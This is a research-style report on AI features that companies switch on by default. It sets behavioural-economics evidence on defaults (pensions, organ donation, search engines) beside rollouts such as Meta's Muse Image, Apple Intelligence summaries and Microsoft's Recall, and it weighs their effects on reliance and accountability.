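# AI features that are on by default: effects on reliance and accountability

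## What does it mean for an AI feature to be on by default?

An AI feature is on by default if it runs unless the user acts to stop it. AI Overviews in Google Search are a familiar example. When someone searches for how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, a short AI-written answer may appear above the usual links. The user didn't ask for this summary. Google's software decides for each search whether to add one.

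Similar features now come with email, word processors, phones, browsers and messaging apps. They are common enough that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has published *How to Turn Off AI Tools*, which covers products from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung. Their spread raises the questions of how far the default changes what people use, believe and check, and who is accountable when the output is wrong. Both questions are hard to discuss while "on by default" can mean several different things.

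### Four design decisions

A company that ships an AI feature decides whether the feature starts on, how prominent it is, how hard it is to switch off, and whether it stays off after updates. The company can change any one of these without changing the others, though people often treat them as a single choice.

In the strict sense, a feature's default is the state it starts in. According to Consumer Reports, recent operating system updates turned on Apple Intelligence, a set of tools that summarise messages, edit writing and rank notifications. Owners of compatible phones could therefore get a new default on a phone they already had.

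Prominence is how visible a feature is, through its position, size, order and repetition. When Meta brought its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe, it placed the chatbot's button above the "New Chat" button and showed AI suggestions to people searching for a contact or a conversation, according to Computing's *Meta rolls out AI on WhatsApp in Europe*. A feature can be present without being very prominent. Windows users who cannot easily uninstall Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can still unpin it from the taskbar and the Start menu. A feature that is off can also be prominent if the software keeps inviting people to try it. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* explains that the switch that blocks AI in the browser also stops pop-ups and reminders, presumably for this reason.

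Some AI features are harder to turn off than others. Samsung puts the main controls for its AI features on a single settings page. Someone who uninstalls the Copilot app from Windows 11 Home, however, will still find Copilot in Word and Excel, and has to clear a checkbox in each program and restart it. On Windows 11 Pro, removing Copilot means editing the system's configuration, which Consumer Reports expects most people not to attempt. Gmail has one setting that turns off nearly everything related to AI, but it also turns off the spelling and grammar checks. A user who wants to keep those has to find and disable the AI writing features one at a time.

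AI features also differ in whether a user's choice lasts. eWeek's *Firefox to Give Users Full Control Over AI Features* describes software that resets people's settings after an upgrade as a common frustration, and Mozilla has said that Firefox users' AI preferences will stay in place. By contrast, users have to select Google's Web filter again after each search. The filter reduces the results page to plain text links, with no AI Overview. Some people use an outside tool, UDM14, that sends every search straight to the filtered view.

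Evidence about one of these decisions does not automatically apply to the others. Suppose an experiment moves an AI answer from the top of a page to the bottom, and fewer people read it. Researchers could not use that finding about prominence to work out how many people would turn the answer on if it were off by default.

### From opt-in to unremovable

Companies also differ in how much say they give the user over whether a feature is there at all. From most say to least, the arrangements are:

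- Opt-in: the user must act to start the feature. Recall, on Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, takes snapshots of the screen every few seconds so that the user can search them later. Under the terms in Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Windows saves no snapshots until the user opts in, each user of a shared computer opts in separately, and anyone who wants Recall gone can remove it.
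- Active choice: the company asks the user to decide and preselects nothing. Recall's set-up screen comes close to this. Neowin, a technology news site, described it as a plain question with two buttons, "No" and "Yes".
- Opt-out: the feature runs until the user stops it. Apple Intelligence works this way on the devices where an update has turned it on, and one toggle in the settings turns it off.
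- Unremovable: the user has no setting that turns the feature off. Google puts AI Overviews in this group in Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, its help page on the subject.

A company that asks users whether they want a feature must still decide what happens if they don't answer. Microsoft announced in its June 2024 *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would be off for users who made no choice. Another company could ask the same question and treat silence as a yes. SecurityWeek reported at the time that Microsoft had first planned to ship Recall switched on, with checkboxes for opting out, and changed the plan after security researchers showed how malware might steal the stored data. The feature was much the same under both plans, so the technology did not determine the default.

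Google defends the lack of an off switch for AI Overviews by saying that they are a core part of Search, like knowledge panels, the fact boxes that appear with some results, which users cannot turn off either. In *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, Tangermann (2026) objects that the summaries come before the actual sources and are often wrong, and argues that Google could very easily build an AI-free version. Google does let users turn off the experimental AI features it tests in Search Labs. But in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, Corbett (2026) could offer only workarounds for the standard summaries.

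A feature can be impossible to remove without being compulsory. In 2025, WhatsApp called Meta AI "entirely optional" but gave users no way to take its button off the screen, which annoyed many of them, according to DailyAI's *WhatsApp users angry over “optional” Meta AI that can’t be turned off* (2025). The feature was still optional because nobody had to press the button. Meta AI's chat answers are an on-demand display, meaning that the AI output appears only when the user asks for it. An AI Overview is harder to decline because the output is already on the page, and a person may have read half of it before deciding whether they wanted it.

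Some arrangements do not fit the range neatly. In November 2026 Google announced that, from early 2027, its AI tools will be "entirely off" for American school pupils unless the people who run a school's accounts enable them (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). This is opt-in, and Google presented it as a response to what schools had asked for. But a school that declines the AI tools also loses Google Search because, as a Google vice-president told the New York Times, "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*).

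Google said that the policy gave schools "more choice, not less". Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called it an attempt to "hold school districts hostage", according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*. Los Angeles had reportedly been using another company's app to block AI Overviews since September. The starting state is cautious, but a school has to give something up to keep it. The choice also belongs to an administrator rather than to the pupils it affects. Office workers can be in the same position, since disabling Copilot on a work computer may require a systems administrator.

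### Display, data and action

A default can determine whether AI output appears on the screen. It can also determine whether a company may use someone's personal data, for instance to train its models, or whether an AI system may act for the user by sending a message or buying something. Companies often provide separate switches for these, though sometimes they provide a switch for only some of them.

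The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, distinguishes turning off an AI feature from opting out of AI training in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). A person may find an AI feature useful and still not want the company to train on the work they do with it. A company may also let people refuse training without letting them remove the feature. Webwise, an Irish online safety service, told readers that they could not hide Meta AI in WhatsApp but could object to Meta training its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram data. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, described in December a new setting that lets people stop Google from using their saved media to train its AI models. The setting does not remove AI Overviews. Recall's switch also mostly controls data, since it determines whether Windows stores the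 snapshots at all.

The rest of this report is mainly about the display of AI output. Personal data comes up only where a case depends on it. Actions taken by an AI system raise a separate problem, because a reader can check a wrong sentence before acting on it, but a message the system sent to the wrong person has already been delivered.

### Use, trust and reliance

Switching a feature on for everyone exposes many people to it, but that doesn't necessarily mean they trust it or rely on it. Someone uses a feature if they open it or have it running. Trust is the belief that the system is dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on an AI output, rather than just seeing it.

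Researchers commonly measure reliance as the share of an AI system's suggestions that people accept, as Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, explain. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and the most direct measure is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. There is no agreed rate at which acceptance becomes excessive. Figliè and colleagues list three tests that researchers have used:

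- People accept suggestions more often than the system is right.
- People accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones.
- People accept wrong suggestions, in cases where they would have been correct on their own, at a higher rate than they accept right suggestions in cases where they would have been mistaken.

A made-up case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A person accepts 80 of the answers more or less at random, including 64 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 80%, no higher than the system's accuracy. It is also the same for right and wrong answers, and if the person is equally careless about the questions they could have answered alone, the last test shows no problem either. The share of wrong suggestions accepted, also 80%, does reveal the problem, but it should be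 reported alongside a measure of how many correct answers were rejected. Someone who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero but has also rejected 80 correct answers, which researchers call underreliance.

The test that takes account of a person's own judgement also requires knowing what that judgement would have been. In an experiment, researchers can ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. But an AI summary at the top of a search page may be the first answer the reader sees, so researchers often have no earlier opinion to compare it with and need a second group who never saw the summary.

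Many researchers treat reliance as a consequence of trust, but other things affect it too. A person in a hurry may accept an answer they would not vouch for. Figliè and colleagues mention time pressure, training and confidence scores among the influences on reliance, and cite earlier studies that link overreliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

Their own experiment gives reason not to infer reliance from convenience. In it, 134 industrial decision-makers used either a conventional dashboard or a chatbot built on a large language model for three tasks of increasing complexity. People found the chatbot less mentally demanding overall and finished the easier tasks faster with it. Neither tool was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. However, the researchers measured intended reliance, which is how willing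 people said they were to depend on the tool next time. They did not observe whether people accepted or rejected wrong answers, and people may not act as they said they would when they are busy.

The gap between use and reliance is especially wide when a feature is on by default. A count of everyone who received an AI summary includes people who scrolled past it and people who checked it against the links, as well as those who accepted it without checking.

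### Accountability

Accountability for a wrong output comes down to two questions. Who must explain the error and correct it? And who pays for the harm?

On its help page, Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. A reader who spots an error can press a thumbs-down button under the summary, choose to report a problem and pick a category. Google says these reports help it improve the feature, but it does not promise on that page to reply or to correct the summary. Much of the work of catching errors therefore falls to readers, including those who would have turned the feature off if they could. The owner of a restaurant that an AI Overview wrongly describes as closed may not know there is an error to report.

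Compensation is separate from correction and explanation. A company might correct that summary within the hour and owe the restaurant nothing for the customers it lost, or it might pay compensation and never explain how the mistake happened. There may also be more than one organisation to ask. The provider makes or supplies the AI feature, and the deployer uses it in its own work. If a school turns on Google Search with its AI features, Google is the provider and the school is the deployer. A parent whose child has handed in homework based on a false summary could reasonably complain to either.

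## How strongly do defaults steer people, and why?

A company's responsibility for turning a feature on by default depends partly on how many people would have turned it on themselves. If nearly everyone would have, the default changed little. For more than twenty years, economists and psychologists have studied how defaults affect people's choices, mostly outside AI, by comparing what people do when an option starts on with what similar people do when it starts off.

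### Pensions and the share of default-followers

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement plan that takes contributions out of an employee's pay. Employees traditionally had to sign up for it. In 1998 one large company began to enrol new staff automatically at 3% of pay, leaving them free to change the rate or drop out. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after the change. About 86% of new employees took part when the plan was the default, against 50% when they had to choose it, according to the summary in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021).

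The share of people who have a feature when it starts on, minus the share who have it when it starts off, is the share of default-followers, people who keep whichever setting they start with. Here that is 86% − 50% = 36%. Out of 100 new employees, about 50 would join the plan under either arrangement, 14 would stay out under either, and the other 36 would be in the plan only if it started on.

The calculation assumes that the two groups of employees were otherwise alike. This is plausible but not certain, because Madrian and Shea compared people hired at different times rather than randomly assigning them. It also assumes that nobody would sign up when left alone but drop out when enrolled automatically. If some people would, *a* − *b* is the share of followers minus the share of these contrarians, so the true share of followers is above 36%.

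The share of people who keep a default option doesn't show how much the default influenced them. Measuring that also requires the share who would choose the option if it were off by default. Suppose 86% of an employer's staff are in a pension plan that enrolls them automatically. If 83% would have joined on their own, the default changed the outcome for 3 people in 100. If only 6% would have joined, it changed the outcome for 80. Similarly, when a technology company announces that 86% of its users have kept an AI feature on, readers can't tell how many would have turned it on themselves. The company may not know either, unless it has also released the feature switched off to a comparable group.

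Automatic enrolment can also put people in a pension plan without giving them a good pension. Madrian and Shea found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default investment, which very few earlier employees had chosen together. Some would probably have saved more if they had been required to choose. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea warned that, in their simulations, default behaviour could leave total 401(k) savings lower after only a few years than a plan that required an active decision.

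Later findings are less discouraging than that warning but more modest than the enrolment figures. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed employees in nine 401(k) plans and accounted for people who change jobs and cash out their savings when they leave. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by about 0.6% of income. So a default can move 36 people in 100 on the outcome it directly sets but have a much smaller effect on the outcome the policy is meant to improve.

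### Organ donation: consent and transplants

The same gap appears in the most famous default study, by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, published in *Science* in 2003. They began with an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new American state and decided whether to be organ donors. The share who chose to donate was 42% in the group that started as non-donors, 82% in the group that started as donors, and 79% in a third group that had to choose with nothing preselected.

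This third group makes the experiment more informative than the pension comparison. Default-followers made up 40% of people (82% − 42%), but the active-choice result was within three points of the opt-out result. Most default-followers therefore seem to have been willing to donate if asked, but did not switch when the form started at "no". However, the groups were small and the choice was hypothetical.

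Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Where people had to register as donors, the share who had consented ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Where the law presumed consent, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. The chart of these results became standard in talks on behavioural science, and *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) suggests that it helped persuade countries such as Uruguay and Chile to change their laws.

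The chart shows how many people are willing donors on paper, but people often misread it as showing actual donation rates. In countries with presumed consent, everyone who has not objected counts as consenting, including those who have never thought about it. Healy (2008) points out in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement* that the behavioural economist Dan Ariely wrongly presented the figures as evidence that similar countries have very different levels of organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein did look at actual donations. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. That increase is worthwhile, but much smaller than the gap of some 60 percentage points in consent would suggest.

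Relatives can object, doctors may hesitate to act on consent that nobody gave, and a hospital needs staff and equipment to recover an organ in time. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in transplant infrastructure as well. Registration still matters. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where people register by choice. Among brain-dead patients whose organs were medically suitable, recovery rates were 33 to 44 percentage points higher if the patient had registered. Registered patients may have had more willing families to begin with, but a signature also gives those families much stronger evidence of what the patient wanted than a record showing only that the patient never opted out.

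In the same way, an AI setting that a user has left on is only weak evidence that the user wants the feature.

### Effort, endorsement and endowment

The usual explanations for why people stay with a default are that changing it takes effort, that they read it as a recommendation, and that they treat it as something they already have. Jachimowicz and colleagues call these ease, endorsement and endowment, and more than one can apply at once.

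The online donation experiment is a good test of effort because participants could change their answer with one click. The default still made a difference of 40 percentage points, so effort can explain little of that gap, apart from the mental effort of deciding. Effort probably matters more outside the laboratory. Changing one's status in a European country could mean filling in forms, making phone calls and posting letters, and Johnson and Goldstein gave this as one reason why the gap between countries was wider than the gap in their experiment. Chile used to let people opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later began to require a notarised statement. Companies can also add or remove effort, and the legal scholar Lauren Willis has argued that firms often undo defaults that regulators impose on them.

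People may treat a default as a recommendation, and how much weight they give it depends on who set it. Madrian and Shea thought that some employees took a default retirement contribution of 3% as investment advice, perhaps because they assumed the company had a good reason for choosing it. In experiments by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, which Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice. If that holds for software, the same AI default should steer people less when it comes from a company they distrust.

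Endowment, the sense that the default is already one's own, is harder to observe. People usually mind losing something more than they value gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion, so someone who thinks of the default as theirs will see a change as a loss. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel tested a version of this in 2010 by arbitrarily labelling one of several policy options the "status quo". Participants didn't own anything, and choosing differently took no extra work, but Jachimowicz and colleagues report that the label still made the option more attractive.

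Telling people about a default may not weaken its effect. Defaults are a type of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option in question, but not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge.

### How large is the average effect?

Pensions and organ donation are the best-known cases, perhaps because the effects were so large. For a broader view, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in in a meta-analysis covering 73,675 people. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

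Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. Suppose a study compares how much money people save, and savings follow a bell curve in both groups. A *d* of 0.68 means that the average person in the opt-out group saves more than about 75% of the people in the opt-in group.

For yes-or-no choices, researchers need a formula that turns two percentages into a *d*. A common one, and the kind that Jachimowicz and colleagues used, is

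*d* = 2 arcsin √*a* − 2 arcsin √*b*

where *a* and *b* are the same shares as before, written as fractions. The pension figures of 0.86 and 0.50 give a *d* of about 0.80, somewhat above the average. Run in the other direction, the formula shows that a *d* of 0.68 would raise participation from 50% to about 81%, but from 5% to only about 29%. The same *d* therefore corresponds to a different number of default-followers depending on where *b* starts. Across the studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

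The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that fewer people chose the option when it was preselected. An estimated 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who was sampled.

Defaults had more influence on consumer choices, meaning decisions about buying a product or service, and less on environmental ones. The authors speculated that people may hold weaker preferences as consumers. The size of the effect did not detectably depend on whether a study took place in the laboratory or the field, whether the default appeared online or on paper, or whether real money was at stake.

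Few of the original studies had measured which psychological mechanisms mattered, so two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to suggest that the default was recommended (endorsement), make it take effort to change (effort), or present it as the status quo (endowment). Studies with higher ratings for endorsement and endowment had larger effects. Effort ratings were unrelated to the size of the effect.

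This last result is easy to over-interpret, because the coders were making educated guesses and most of the experiments made switching about equally easy, which left little variation to analyze. When researchers do vary the effort required, they find that it matters. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* divided interventions into six groups by the mental process they worked on, and those that made an action easier or harder had the largest average effect, at *d* = 0.52. The null result in the defaults studies therefore doesn't show that a company can hide an off switch three menus deep without affecting how many people use it.

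### The dispute over publication bias

A meta-analysis can only average the studies researchers find, and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. This publication bias inflates averages most when studies are small, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias with a method called trim-and-fill. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so the method adds hypothetical studies where the scatter looks lopsided. It added eight, which raised the average to 0.80. This suggests that the missing studies had large effects, perhaps because researchers don't bother to publish another confirmation of something widely believed. Jachimowicz and colleagues urged caution about these checks because the results varied so much.

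Mertens et al. (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from over 200 studies of nudges in general and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. The group of nudges that includes defaults, which they called "decision structure", was more effective than nudges that only supplied information, according to the summary in *How Well Do Nudges Work?*. They also found what they called a moderate publication bias.

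Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that the bias was severe. They reanalysed the data using many models of how studies come to be published, giving most weight to the models that best predicted the published results. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For the decision-structure group, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the figure for that group was 0.23. They judged the evidence on this group inconclusive, but found evidence against any average effect for information nudges.

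Szaszi and colleagues put the corrected average effect of nudges at about −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). But in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) said they would still expect large and consistent effects in a few cases, including defaults.

Trials run by governments lend some support to this distinction. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials of nudges with all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", published or not. The academic trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, the government trials by 1.4. Since the government sample was free of selective publication, this is strong evidence that journals exaggerate the effect of a typical nudge. But most of the government trials changed the wording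 or design of letters and emails, and hardly any changed a default. The government results are therefore a better guide to how many people would respond to a pop-up inviting them to try an AI assistant than to what happens when the assistant is already running.

There is also a good case against relying on averages at all. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to combining studies that have little in common, and Replication Index observes that an average over such varied interventions does not give the effect of any specific one. For example, averaging the effects of a pension plan and a carbon-offset checkbox does not show how large either effect is. The corrected figure for decision structure has the same problem because it combines defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, and Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately.

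The published average of 0.68 is probably too high, then, though nobody has shown by how much. *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did. Large effects in particular settings are better supported, since the pension result comes from what employees did at a real company. Results from a similar product are a better basis than the average for predicting the effect of an AI default.

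### Search engines

A default search engine is fairly similar to an AI feature that is on by default. It is free, people use it many times a day, and they can change it in a settings menu. Companies clearly value being the default. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices, according to the ruling in the US government's antitrust case against it.

An earlier antitrust case, over web browsers in the 1990s, had already provided suggestive evidence. Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* reports that the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that agreed to distribute it as the default, and from 20% to 30% at other providers. But providers chose whether to sign up, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

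In spring 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American computer users who searched with either Google or Microsoft's Bing for an experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used for the next two months, and 1,461 kept it until the end. The experiment let the researchers separate three explanations for staying with Google that look identical in usage figures: a person may prefer Google, may prefer Bing but find switching too much bother, or may never have considered the question.

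The researchers first asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default, then gave them step-by-step help in setting it. This removed the effort of switching and made users pay attention to the choice, so the results should reflect their preferences. Only 1.2% switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google. Yet more than half of the Google users had said in the first survey that they used Google because it was their browser's default. People may start using a product because it is the default and also choose it when asked.

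The researchers paid another group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. About 81% accepted. Bing's share of the group's searches was 73% during the paid period, fell to 50% after a week, and levelled off at around 40% after four weeks. In a control group it stayed at about 1%, so the switch was still adding roughly 39 percentage points to Bing's share weeks after the paid period ended.

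In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing. The *a* − *b* calculation counts both groups as default-followers, so it measures how many people a default moved, but not how many of them are glad of it.

To distinguish forgetting from effort, the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the results. In it, a fraction of users, written φ, never reconsider their default. The rest eventually compare the two search engines and switch if the other one seems better by more than the cost of switching. The alternative's long-run market share is then

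(1 − φ) × (the share of attentive users who would switch)

The researchers estimated that 34% of users (φ) are permanently inattentive and found that the cost of switching was negligible. If those figures are right, a rival that every attentive user preferred could still win only 66% of the market, and simplifying the settings menu would hardly help. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, including that people are either permanently inattentive or certain to notice eventually. But it fits the results from the group paid to use Bing for two days. Bing still had about 40% of that group's searches after four weeks, partly because people had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

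Preferences also depended on the default. The researchers offered another group of Google users $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again and helped them do it. Of those who switched for $10, 33% decided to stay with Bing, compared with 1.2% of the first group, who had the same choice without the two-week trial. Two-thirds of those who stayed and answered the exit survey said Bing was better than they had expected. An active choice shows what people want at that moment, but they may want it partly because an earlier default kept them from trying anything else.

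By the model's estimate, a screen asking Chrome users to choose a search engine would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but so many people would end up with a search engine they disliked that the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year. The researchers also simulated a compromise in which browsers start with Bing and ask users to choose after a while. Google's share fell by 15 points, and users were about as well off as before.

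These figures come from desktop computers, and the researchers expect that switching may be harder on phones. Their participants took online surveys for money and were younger and better educated than the average American. Three of the five authors had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

More fundamentally, participants in the experiment had changed their search engine themselves, so they knew that it had changed and how to change it back. A user whose email program starts summarising messages after an overnight update has not had that experience. Inattention could easily keep more users on the default than in the experiment, although a feature that gets in the way every morning may attract attention that a search engine does not.

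## What happened when companies switched AI features on for everyone?

When a company switches on an AI feature for everyone, people may find out from a news story or a mistake. Reports of a rollout show who noticed, what went wrong and what made the company back down. They rarely include a comparison group, so we can't tell from them how many people changed their behavior because of the default.

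### Muse Image

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, inside its Meta AI chatbot. One function let people tag a public Instagram account and generate new pictures from its photos. This worked on any adult's public account unless the owner had opted out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. Meta excluded private accounts and those of people under 18.

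The default setting let others use people's public Instagram photos in Muse Image, Meta's AI image generator, even if those people had never opened it. Instagram didn't tell them when someone used their photos this way. On a support page quoted in Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos*, Meta promised to notify people when another public account reused their post in a remix or sticker, but not when someone used it to make an AI image.

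To opt out, account owners had to find the section on sharing and reuse in Instagram's settings and turn off separate switches for posts and reels (short videos). MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* warned that this would not delete pictures people had already made. Some users complained that the setting later turned back on, and one posted a screen recording of it happening, according to Free Press Journal's *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*.

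Criticism came quickly. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that the setting should be opt-in because this was a new use of photos that people had been posting for years. The talent agency CAA asked for "clear, documented consent", and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Meta responded that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. That didn't address the main objection, because people may not have consented even to a harmless picture of themselves.

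On 10 July, about 77 hours after publishing its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta added a note to it saying that account tagging had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. The rest of Muse Image remained available. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Meta did not say how many pictures people had made with the tagging function or how many accounts they had drawn on, so the scale of any harm is unknown. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that the technology was not particularly novel. People objected mainly to the lack of notice, the automatic opt-in and the risk of impersonation.

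### An advertiser that had not noticed

Two weeks earlier, a different Meta default had gone unnoticed at REI, an outdoor retailer with its own marketing department. REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in an AI image tool. The setting was on by default in Ads Manager, the software businesses use to run adverts on Meta's platforms. The tool altered a supplier's photo of a bicycle, and the visibly deformed result ran as an Instagram advert for about a week before REI's staff noticed and removed it. REI said it had not knowingly opted in.

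This is a single case, and nobody has published how often the tool spoiled an advert. But it suggests that casual users aren't the only ones who overlook defaults, because REI was paying for the advert and had staff responsible for it.

PPC Land describes the two episodes as part of a pattern in which Meta releases a feature with a broad default and narrows it only after sustained public objection. Muse Image fits that description. In the REI case, PPC Land reports that the retailer removed its own advert, but does not report that Meta changed the default for other advertisers.

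### Apple Intelligence

The errors in Apple's notification summaries came before Apple turned the feature on by default, although the summaries are often cited as an example of the harm a default can do. Apple made the first Apple Intelligence features opt-in when it released them in October 2024 (Apple, 2024). Phones running iOS 18.1 or 18.2 added the AI features only if their owners agreed, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 automatically enables Apple Intelligence for users, requires opt-out to disable*.

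One of those features condenses several notifications from an app into a sentence. In December 2024 it turned a BBC alert into the false news that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. It also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). The summaries appeared beside the news organisations' logos, so readers had good reason to think that journalists had written them.

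The BBC complained that month. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make clearer which text was AI-written, and that press groups said this was not enough. On 16 January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of iOS 18.3.

iOS 18.3 was also the update that switched Apple Intelligence on by default, for people setting up a new phone and for those upgrading an old one. Apple still labelled the suite a beta, meaning unfinished software, as Heise's *Apple switches Apple Intelligence on automatically in future* pointed out. So within a few weeks Apple withdrew the part of the suite that had caused the most trouble and gave the rest to everyone with a compatible phone.

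The people who received the false Mangione alert had therefore agreed, in a sense, to Apple Intelligence, a bundle that also edited their writing and removed strangers from their photos. Someone could want those features without wanting a small language model to rewrite the news, so opting in is weaker evidence of consent when one answer covers many features.

Readers could turn off the whole suite, or only the summaries, in the phone's settings. Starting with iOS 18.3, they could also turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. Apple put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning that they "may contain errors", according to Thurrott's *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 and macOS Sequoia 15.3*. These controls would have been of little use to the BBC, because they were on its readers' phones.

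News summaries returned six months later in a test version of iOS 26, and this time users had something close to an active choice. After installing it, they saw a screen for choosing which categories of app to summarise, including news, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Each news summary was labelled as written by Apple Intelligence. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* reported that the set-up screen included a warning that summarising might change a headline's meaning and an instruction to verify the information.

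Apple said it had improved the summaries, but 9to5Mac found the company not "particularly forthcoming" about how. Outsiders could see the new question and the new label, but they could not tell whether the error rate had fallen.

Google took a narrower approach on its Pixel phones. Google says the phones' AI summaries cover messaging apps and that users have to turn them on. A garbled summary of a group chat can still mislead someone, but it doesn't attribute a false headline to a newspaper.

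### Recall

Recall is the only one of these features whose default changed before its public release. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and, after the security researchers' warnings, switched it from opt-out to opt-in on 7 June. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Controversial Windows Recall Feature* (2024) quotes Pavan Davuluri, who ran the Windows division, as saying Microsoft had heard "a clear signal" that it could make it easier for people to choose.

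The same announcement contained security changes, which kurtsh (2024) summarised. Users would have to prove they were present, through Windows' face, fingerprint or PIN sign-in, before viewing snapshots. Microsoft would also encrypt the search database and decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in.

These changes addressed a different problem from the new default. Making Recall opt-in reduced the number of people with snapshots that could be stolen, but it did not protect those who opted in. The first design had kept users' data mostly in readable text, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss. Microsoft reversed the default within weeks, but the security changes took much longer. On 13 June it cancelled the wide preview planned for the following week and said that volunteer testers would get Recall first. They received a redesigned version in November, and Recall reached general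 release in April 2025.

Making Recall opt-in didn't make it a success. Slashdot's *Microsoft Weighs Retreat From Windows 11 AI Push* (2026) relayed a report that people inside Microsoft regarded the current version as a failure and were considering reworking or renaming it. The report also said Microsoft had paused work on adding Copilot buttons to more of Windows' built-in apps. It would be useful to know how many owners had turned Recall on, though a low figure might mean either that people didn't want it or that they never thought about it after pressing "No" on the set-up screen.

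### Firefox and the off switch that few people used

AI features that people quietly like seldom make the news, so looking only at scandals would give a poor idea of how defaults usually work out. Firefox's translation feature, which uses machine learning to translate web pages, seems to be one of these quietly liked features. Most people found value in it, according to Enzor-DeMeo (2026) in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*.

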